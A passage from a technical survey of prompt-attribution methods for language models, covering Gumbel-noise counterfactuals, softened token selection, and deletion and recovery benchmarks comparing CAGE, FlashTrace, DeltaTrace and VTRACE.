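Regeneration still takes much more computation than rescoring. With 5 altered prompts for each of 40 sentences, the model has to generate 200 responses. At 300 tokens each, that takes 60,000 sequential steps, whereas rescoring takes 200 forward passes. But regeneration lets MExGen work with a commercial model that returns only text.

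### Separating the prompt's effect from sampling noise

Under sampling, the same prompt can produce different responses. With the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, two independent draws give different tokens 49% of the time.

Random variation between responses can give an irrelevant sentence a score above zero. Suppose that new responses to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.80 to the original response. Dropping an irrelevant sentence leaves that average at 0.80. If the analyst compares this with 1, the similarity of the original response to itself, the sentence gets a score of 0.20. The right comparison is with new responses to the full prompt, which gives a score of 0.

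The other problem is that similarity varies around its average. If a relevant sentence lowers the average similarity by 0.05, to 0.75, that effect is much smaller than the random difference between two single responses, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. The analyst needs about 32 responses to each prompt before the effect is twice its standard error. Greedy selection removes this random variation, but it may not reproduce a response that the model originally sampled.

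Averaging over many responses is useful when the analyst cares only about the final answer. Each new response is scored 1 if it reaches the same answer as the original and 0 otherwise, so the average estimates the probability of reaching that answer by any route. Row attribution misses this probability when it covers only the answer's tokens.

To explain one particular response, we can reuse the Gumbel noise from the original run when the model generates the new response. Any difference between the two texts then comes from the change in the prompt. In the earlier example, the second token's total of logit and noise was 0.69 higher than the first token's. If a change in the prompt raises the first token's logit by 0.5, the model still picks the second token, but if it raises it by 1, the model picks the first token and the texts diverge.

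Chatzi and colleagues save memory by storing the state of the random number generator at each step, instead of a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. When the model resumes in the middle of a response, restarting the generator from its original seed would match the random numbers to the wrong positions.

Sharing the noise also gives a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability: the new run can replace the original token only with one whose probability has risen relative to the original token's. They changed one token in each of 2,000 responses, twice per response, and had the model write the rest again. The new text stayed closer to the original with shared noise than with fresh noise.

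Small edits can have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra ends up alone after finding a treasure that fades away. Changing her name to Maeve produced a story that began in the same way but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love.

The same technique can separate direct from indirect effects. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate fictional census records in which a person's sex came early and income came near the end. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex, kept the other attributes before income fixed, and had the model regenerate the income. To measure the total effect, they had it regenerate every attribute after sex, including occupation. For most people, income stayed the same or moved in the expected direction, down for men changed to women and up for women changed to men. The changes in income varied more when the attributes in between could also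 change. Comparing median incomes in the original records would have missed these effects, because the medians were the same for men and women.

These experiments edit the response, not the prompt, and Chatzi and colleagues mention feature attribution only as a possible use. But their causal model allows changes to the prompt, and *Gumbel Machine* replays noise with an altered prompt. An analyst could remove one sentence at a time from the prompt, replay the noise and compare the responses using one of MExGen's measures.

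If nobody recorded the noise, it can be inferred. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) draws noise values that would have produced the observed text and uses them to generate the counterfactual. Many noise values fit the same text, so this method gives a range of possible responses rather than one. Both this method and replaying recorded noise require the model's logits, so neither works with text output alone.

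The counterfactual also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the original run selected B. A change in the prompt then makes the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the same random numbers, Gumbel-max must select B again because B's probability grew by the largest factor. Another common sampler gives each token an interval as wide as its probability and selects the token whose interval contains a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.45 selects B before the change but A after it. Both samplers select tokens with the correct probabilities, so the model alone does not determine what it would have written.

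*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model originally selected. Shared noise therefore favours the original wording. This helps remove accidental differences, but may also make a prompt change look less important than it would over many fresh responses.

### Softening token selection

A gradient can pass through token selection if the model receives a blend of tokens instead of a single one. Researchers developed the techniques for this to train models, and apparently no published method uses them to attribute a response to its prompt. They would allow an indirect effect to be computed from gradients, but each has a drawback that matters more for explanation than for training.

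Gumbel-softmax, the technique that Jang and colleagues proposed, replaces the argmax in the Gumbel-max trick with a softmax:

$$\tilde{y}_v = \frac{\exp\big((z_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((z_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}.$$

The next step receives the blend $\sum_v \tilde{y}_v \, e(v)$ of all the token embeddings. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the blend closer to a single token's embedding. With totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, the weights are 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the second token has more than 99.8% of the weight.

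The scalar example shows how much depends on this setting. The model selects A when $x$ exceeds 0.5, and the next logit is $2x$, plus 3 if it selected A. Let A have the logit $x$ and B the logit $1 - x$, and leave out the noise. The softened next logit is then

$$2x + 3 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(2x - 1)/\tau\big)}.$$

| Temperature | Softened next logit at $x = 0.6$ | Gradient at $x = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
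| 1 | 2.85 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.84 | 8.3 |
| 0.05 | 4.15 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.20 | 2.0 |

The real next logit is 4.2. A low temperature reproduces it, but the gradient then returns to 2, which is only the direct effect. Higher temperatures can give an indirect effect of almost any size up to about 7, but the computation differs more from the real one as the temperature rises. No temperature is correct, because the hard selection has no useful slope for the softened one to approximate.

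Integrated Gradients would do better on the softened function. At a temperature of 0.05, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.6 raises the softened logit by 4.15, close to the true change of 4.2, and the scores would account for all of that increase if the numerical sum had enough points on the steep part. With many prompt tokens, however, how the jump is divided among them depends on the shape of the ramp, as in the work of Merrill and colleagues. The model would also have to process blends of embeddings that did not occur in training, and the software would have to keep the intermediate results of every generation step for the backward pass.

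Straight-through gradients avoid feeding blends to the model by using the real selected token in the forward pass and the gradient of the softened selection in the backward pass. The text is therefore what the model would normally generate, but the gradient is that of a different function. In the scalar example, the gradient takes the same values as in the table, so it still depends on the temperature. It can also miss an effect completely. The earlier function $f(z) = 3z^2 - 2z^3$ rises from 0 to 1, but its straight-through gradient is zero at every temperature because it is flat at both ends.

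The score-function estimator samples complete responses without any blending, gives each one a value, and multiplies that value by the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the prompt. On average, this product equals the exact indirect effect on the expected value, which is the quantity in the formula from Schulman and colleagues. The value can be anything that depends only on the text, such as whether the answer is correct, and does not have to be differentiable.

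The drawback is that single-sample estimates are noisy. In the version of the scalar example with smooth probabilities, the model selects A with probability 0.73 at $x = 0.6$, and the average next logit has a slope of 7.9. Sampling A gives an estimate of 13.3 and sampling B gives −6.8, both including the direct effect of 2. It takes about 130 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the slope.

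Subtracting the average value from each sample's value reduces the number to about 60. The subtraction doesn't change the estimate on average, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. Liang and colleagues use the same fact to connect counterfactual credit with reinforcement learning. They prove that the average difference in reward between a chosen action and a random alternative sampled from the model equals the action's advantage, a standard training signal. They present this as a goal for extending attribution to training, not as a way to score prompt tokens.

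For a language model, each of those samples would be a full response followed by a backward pass. The result would describe how small changes to the prompt's embeddings affect the model's average behaviour. Someone who wants to know what removing a word would do can measure the effect directly by removing it and regenerating the same number of responses.

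## How the scores are tested and which methods do better

Attribution methods often rank the same prompt tokens differently. Nobody knows the correct order for an ordinary response, so researchers test the scores indirectly. Some remove the highest-scored tokens and measure how far the probability of the response falls. Others use tasks where they know which part of the prompt holds the evidence, and check whether that part gets high scores.

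### Deletion curves: RISE and MAS

The most common deletion test goes by the name RISE. In the version that Pan and colleagues use, it has five steps:

1. Rank the prompt tokens by score, highest first.
2. Mask the top 5% with a filler token and rescore the original response.
3. Mask the next 5%, rescore, and continue until the whole prompt is masked.
4. Rescale the results so that the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0.
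5. Compute the area under the resulting curve.

A lower area is better because it means the highest-scored tokens mattered most. Suppose a prompt has three sentences, and masking them one at a time lowers the rescaled score from 1 to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. The area is 0.30. Masking them in the opposite order might give 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, for an area of 0.70.

RISE depends only on the order of the tokens. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also takes the size of the scores into account. If $r_k$ is the rescaled response score after step $k$ and $m_k$ is the share of the total attribution on the tokens that remain, MAS is the area under

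$$r_k + |r_k - m_k|.$$

Two methods that rank the three sentences identically can therefore get different MAS values:

| Sentences masked | $r_k$ | $m_k$ for scores of 6, 3 and 1 | $m_k$ for scores of 3.4, 3.3 and 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of scores have a RISE of 0.30, but the MAS is 0.33 for the first set and 0.50 for the nearly equal scores. The formula in Pan and colleagues' paper uses the share of attribution already removed, which would penalise even a perfect match. Liang and colleagues, who ran the released test, describe it as using the share that remains.

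The insertion test starts from a fully masked prompt and restores the highest-scored tokens first, so a larger area is better.

RISE values from different papers are often not comparable because the papers rescale different quantities. Liang and colleagues rescale the log-probability of the response, while Yuan and colleagues rescale its average probability per token (a geometric mean). For example, a 100-token response might have a log-probability of −20 with the full prompt, −70 halfway through the test and −120 at the end. Its rescaled value at the halfway point would be 0.50 by the first method and 0.38 by the second. Rescaling the probability of the whole response would give a value of almost 0.

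### Recovery rate and attribution coverage

Pan and colleagues measure the recovery rate, the share of known evidence tokens among the top 10% of prompt tokens, on tasks from RULER. In the retrieval tasks, the evidence is sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y", hidden in unrelated essays. In variable tracking, it is the chain of assignments that leads to the answer. They keep only correct answers, since a model that answered wrongly may not have used the evidence.

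The 10% limit can make a perfect result impossible. If the evidence fills 160 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, only 100 tokens fit into the top 10%, so the recovery rate cannot exceed 62.5%.

Walker and Ewetz use a different measure, attribution coverage, for arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. If a problem has $n$ necessary sentences and $r_j$ is the share of all the attribution that falls on sentence $j$, coverage is

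$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ \frac{1}{2n} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2n} \right].$$

With four necessary sentences, each counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between 12.5% and 37.5%. Shares of 40%, 30%, 15% and 5% give a coverage of 0.5, because only the 30% and 15% shares are within that range.

This measure is seriously flawed because higher coverage may mean only that a method spreads its scores more evenly. In Walker and Ewetz's example, every second sentence is irrelevant. A method that gave every sentence the same score would put half of the attribution on irrelevant sentences, but it would still get a perfect coverage of 1 because every necessary sentence would fall within the allowed range. The best average coverage of any real method was 0.635.

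### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Masking whole tokens produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that treats each score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$. A random draw decides whether each embedding stays or becomes a vector of zeros. The test then measures how far the model's predictions move, using the Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions:

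$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left[ \sum_v \left( \sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v} \right)^2 \right]^{1/2}.$$

Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when all the embeddings are zero. Soft sufficiency keeps the high-scored tokens and measures how much of that distance it avoids. Soft comprehensiveness removes them, keeping each token with probability $1 - s_i$:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

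Higher values are better for both. But Huang and Chan noticed that a method with larger scores keeps more words, and this alone can improve its sufficiency. They measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing (zeroes one token's representation at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
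| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores ranked second among the eight methods in this test, ahead of every established method. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, ranked first, but it kept about three times as many words as the gradient methods.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of $s_i^{\alpha}$ equals $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep 20% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.417$ they become 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38, which keep 50%, and the ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

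After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both the Llama and the Mistral model. No method was clearly best at sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama came from one of the five datasets, BoolQ. Values reached 2.4 on BoolQ and stayed below 1 on the other four. Attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) all did better than Grad-ELLM on Llama when BoolQ was excluded. Huang and Chan also used Grad-ELLM's results on these same metrics to choose how many layers it combines, which gives it a further advantage.

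Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. It is unclear whether the methods ranked the highest-scored words in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task.

### CAGE against row attribution

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution, using five base attributions. One of them, context length probing (CLP), removes sentences and measures the change in the whole predicted distribution. They used two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion, on MorehopQA and two other sets of problems:

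- **Math** has arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, and the part to explain is the final answer.
- **Facts** gives nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for three of them. Walker and Ewetz supplied the response themselves by picking three claims, and the part to explain is two of those.

With the two 8-billion-parameter models, CAGE did better in all 40 deletion comparisons on MorehopQA and Facts, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 on Math, by 16% on average over the four models, and in a further 40 on MorehopQA and Facts with the two smaller models. These are the RISE values for Qwen 3 8B, with row attribution first and CAGE second:

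| Base attribution | MorehopQA | Math | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.207 → 0.159 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.202 → 0.149 | 0.209 → 0.160 |
| CLP | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.161 → 0.158 | 0.185 → 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.210 → 0.202 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.223 → 0.218 | 0.235 → 0.232 |

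The gains are 20% or more for two of the base attributions and small for the others. Some, such as the change from 0.185 to 0.184, are too small to matter. The 120 wins are also not independent, because RISE and MAS are computed from the same masked prompts and responses.

Choosing a better base attribution can help more than switching to CAGE. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, row attribution with CLP scored 0.332 on RISE, while CAGE with Integrated Gradients scored 0.412.

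CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% across all 20. The biggest gain was with ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B, from 0.196 to 0.458. Coverage fell slightly in the other three comparisons. With Integrated Gradients, it fell from 0.160 to 0.151 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.582 to 0.580 on Qwen 3 8B. With attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, it fell from 0.406 to 0.399 on Qwen 3 8B. Giving every sentence an equal score would produce higher coverage than any of these results, so the coverage figures are weak evidence for CAGE, and the deletion tests are stronger evidence.

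### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace, with one extra pass through the reasoning, on MorehopQA and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Liang and colleagues later ran DeltaTrace, which makes no extra passes, on the same released examples. All the results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | RISE, MATH | RISE, MorehopQA | MAS, MATH | MAS, MorehopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
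| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.070 | 0.332 | 0.155 |
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.128 | 0.446 | 0.205 |
| Information Flow Routes (IFR) | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.490 | 0.228 |
| CLP | 0.362 | 0.249 | 0.491 | 0.348 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.458 |
| Removing sentences | 0.380 | 0.249 | 0.520 | 0.347 |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.536 | 0.368 |

FlashTrace beat every older method, but its RISE score on MATH was less than 2% better than that of IFR, the method it builds on. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace by 33% on MATH and 45% on MorehopQA.

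The full comparison covers 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had the best RISE on 10 tasks and the best MAS on 11. On Qwen3.5-9B, it had a better RISE than FlashTrace on 9 tasks and a better MAS on 12.

DeltaTrace did worse on multi-query retrieval, in which the prompt asks for several hidden numbers at once:

| Numbers requested | FlashTrace, RISE | DeltaTrace, RISE | FlashTrace, recovery | DeltaTrace, recovery |
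|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |

The two tests give different rankings here. DeltaTrace puts more of the hidden sentences in its top 10%, but removing its top tokens lowers the probability of the response more slowly. This may be because the response also depends on the question, which names the numbers to find. Deleting the question would lower the response's probability, but only the hidden sentences count toward the recovery rate.

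Recovery rates also depend heavily on which tokens a method may select. On a variable-tracking task with two steps and three parallel chains, Pan and colleagues report recovery rates of 14% for IFR, 21% for AttnLRP and 70% for FlashTrace. When Liang and colleagues restricted the ranking to the body of the passage, with the same 10% limit, IFR recovered 81%, AttnLRP 83% and FlashTrace 72%, although FlashTrace had three extra passes instead of one. IFR and AttnLRP probably did worse without the restriction because they gave their highest scores to tokens outside the passage, such as the question.

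On four variable-tracking tasks, IFR and AttnLRP each averaged 79%, FlashTrace 77% and DeltaTrace 88%. Once the ranking covered only the passage, IFR and AttnLRP found the evidence behind written-out reasoning about as well as FlashTrace, which weakens the case that methods without tracing cannot find it.

The design of the deletion test gives DeltaTrace an advantage. The test ends with the same masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, so DeltaTrace divides up the same total drop that the test measures. Repeating the test with a different filler token would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on this match.

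### VTRACE on images and text

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of questions about images. Their deletion test blurs image regions and replaces words in the question with padding tokens. With Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat all seven other methods on every set.

| Tokens removed or restored | Better RISE in deletion | Better RISE in insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| Image and text | 18.0% | 7.1% |

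The percentages compare VTRACE with the best other method on each set. VTRACE led for both correct and incorrect answers, but by less for incorrect ones. On other models it sometimes did slightly worse than another method. With InternVL3.5-8B, for example, its deletion score on one set was 0.103, compared with 0.101 for FlashTrace.

The sum over routes accounts for much of VTRACE's performance. Without it, the insertion score for image and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470, below FlashTrace's average of 0.573. Some of these routes run only between prompt tokens. Yuan and colleagues did not test a version that blocks routes through generated tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from tracing through the response.

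### What happens when the response stays fixed

In the deletion test, all four papers alter the prompt and measure the probability of the original response, without letting the model write a new one.

| Paper | Text whose probability they measure | What the competing methods explain |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and Ewetz | the original output | the same part of the response as CAGE |
| Pan and colleagues | reasoning and answer | the answer only |
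| Liang and colleagues | reasoning, answer and end marker | for FlashTrace, the answer with one extra pass through the reasoning |
| Yuan and colleagues | the whole response | the whole response |

The drop in the log-probability of a fixed response measures only direct effects, because the test scores each token after the same generated prefix. The reasoning stays in place even when the test removes the facts it was based on. A method can therefore do well by finding the prompt tokens with the largest direct effects on the scored text, without tracing any effects through the reasoning.

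The pens example, in which the model remarks on the colour before it adds 7 and 5, shows how this can penalise a good explanation. Suppose that removing "blue" lowers the log-probability of the response by 3, removing "7" or "5" lowers it by 1 each, and the effects add up. An explanation of the answer should rank the two numbers first. Deleting in that order gives scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and a RISE of 0.63. Deleting "blue" first gives 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and a much better RISE of 0.37, although the colour has nothing to do with the answer.

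Scores also depend on which part of the text a method explains. Pan and colleagues ran FlashTrace on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and changed only its target. Explaining every token after the reasoning gave a RISE of 0.033, while explaining only the last token gave 0.214. On 133 programming exercises, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.013 when explaining all the generated code, while IFR had 0.710 when explaining only the last line. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of target.

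This makes it harder to interpret FlashTrace's lead over the older methods on MATH and MorehopQA, because those methods were used to explain only the answer. A fairer comparison would sum their rows over the whole response, the form of row attribution that matches the test, but Pan and colleagues did not include it.

Walker and Ewetz are less clear about what they measure. They define the output as the part of the response being explained, but they also describe their curve as showing the generation probability. If the test covers only the answer, it measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer, which row attribution is meant to capture. If it covers the whole response, CAGE has an advantage because it includes rows for the reasoning, while row attribution includes only the answer's rows. CAGE's large gains with sentence removal fit a test of the whole response better, because row attribution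 with sentence removal already measures how far the answer's log-probability falls when each sentence is removed and so should be hard to beat on the answer alone.

DeltaTrace's results fit this analysis. It explains the whole fixed response directly, and it usually scores higher than FlashTrace, which traces credit through the reasoning. A method can therefore do well on these tests without tracing, so a good score doesn't establish that tracing works. The results don't show that tracing is useless either, because DeltaTrace also differs from FlashTrace in how it handles each operation, in keeping negative scores and in its choice of reference prompt. The tests also leave out indirect effects, which matter to someone who wants to know why the model reached an answer.

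Testing those effects would require masking part of the prompt, having the model generate new reasoning, and measuring how often it still reaches the same answer. With 20 masking steps and 50 new responses at each step, testing one ranking would take 1,000 responses. A version that needs fewer responses could mask only the 10% of tokens that each method ranks highest and compare the results.

### Completeness and deletion

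Checking completeness requires only the sum of the scores and two runs of the model, but Nguyen found that completeness error was only weakly related to deletion performance, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

A weak relationship makes sense because the two checks measure different properties. Doubling every score ruins completeness but doesn't change the ranking, so RISE stays the same. Swapping the scores of the most and least important tokens ruins the ranking but doesn't change the total. A method can therefore have a small completeness error without giving its highest scores to the tokens that matter most. It can also have a good deletion curve even if a score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a change of 0.8 in the log-probability.
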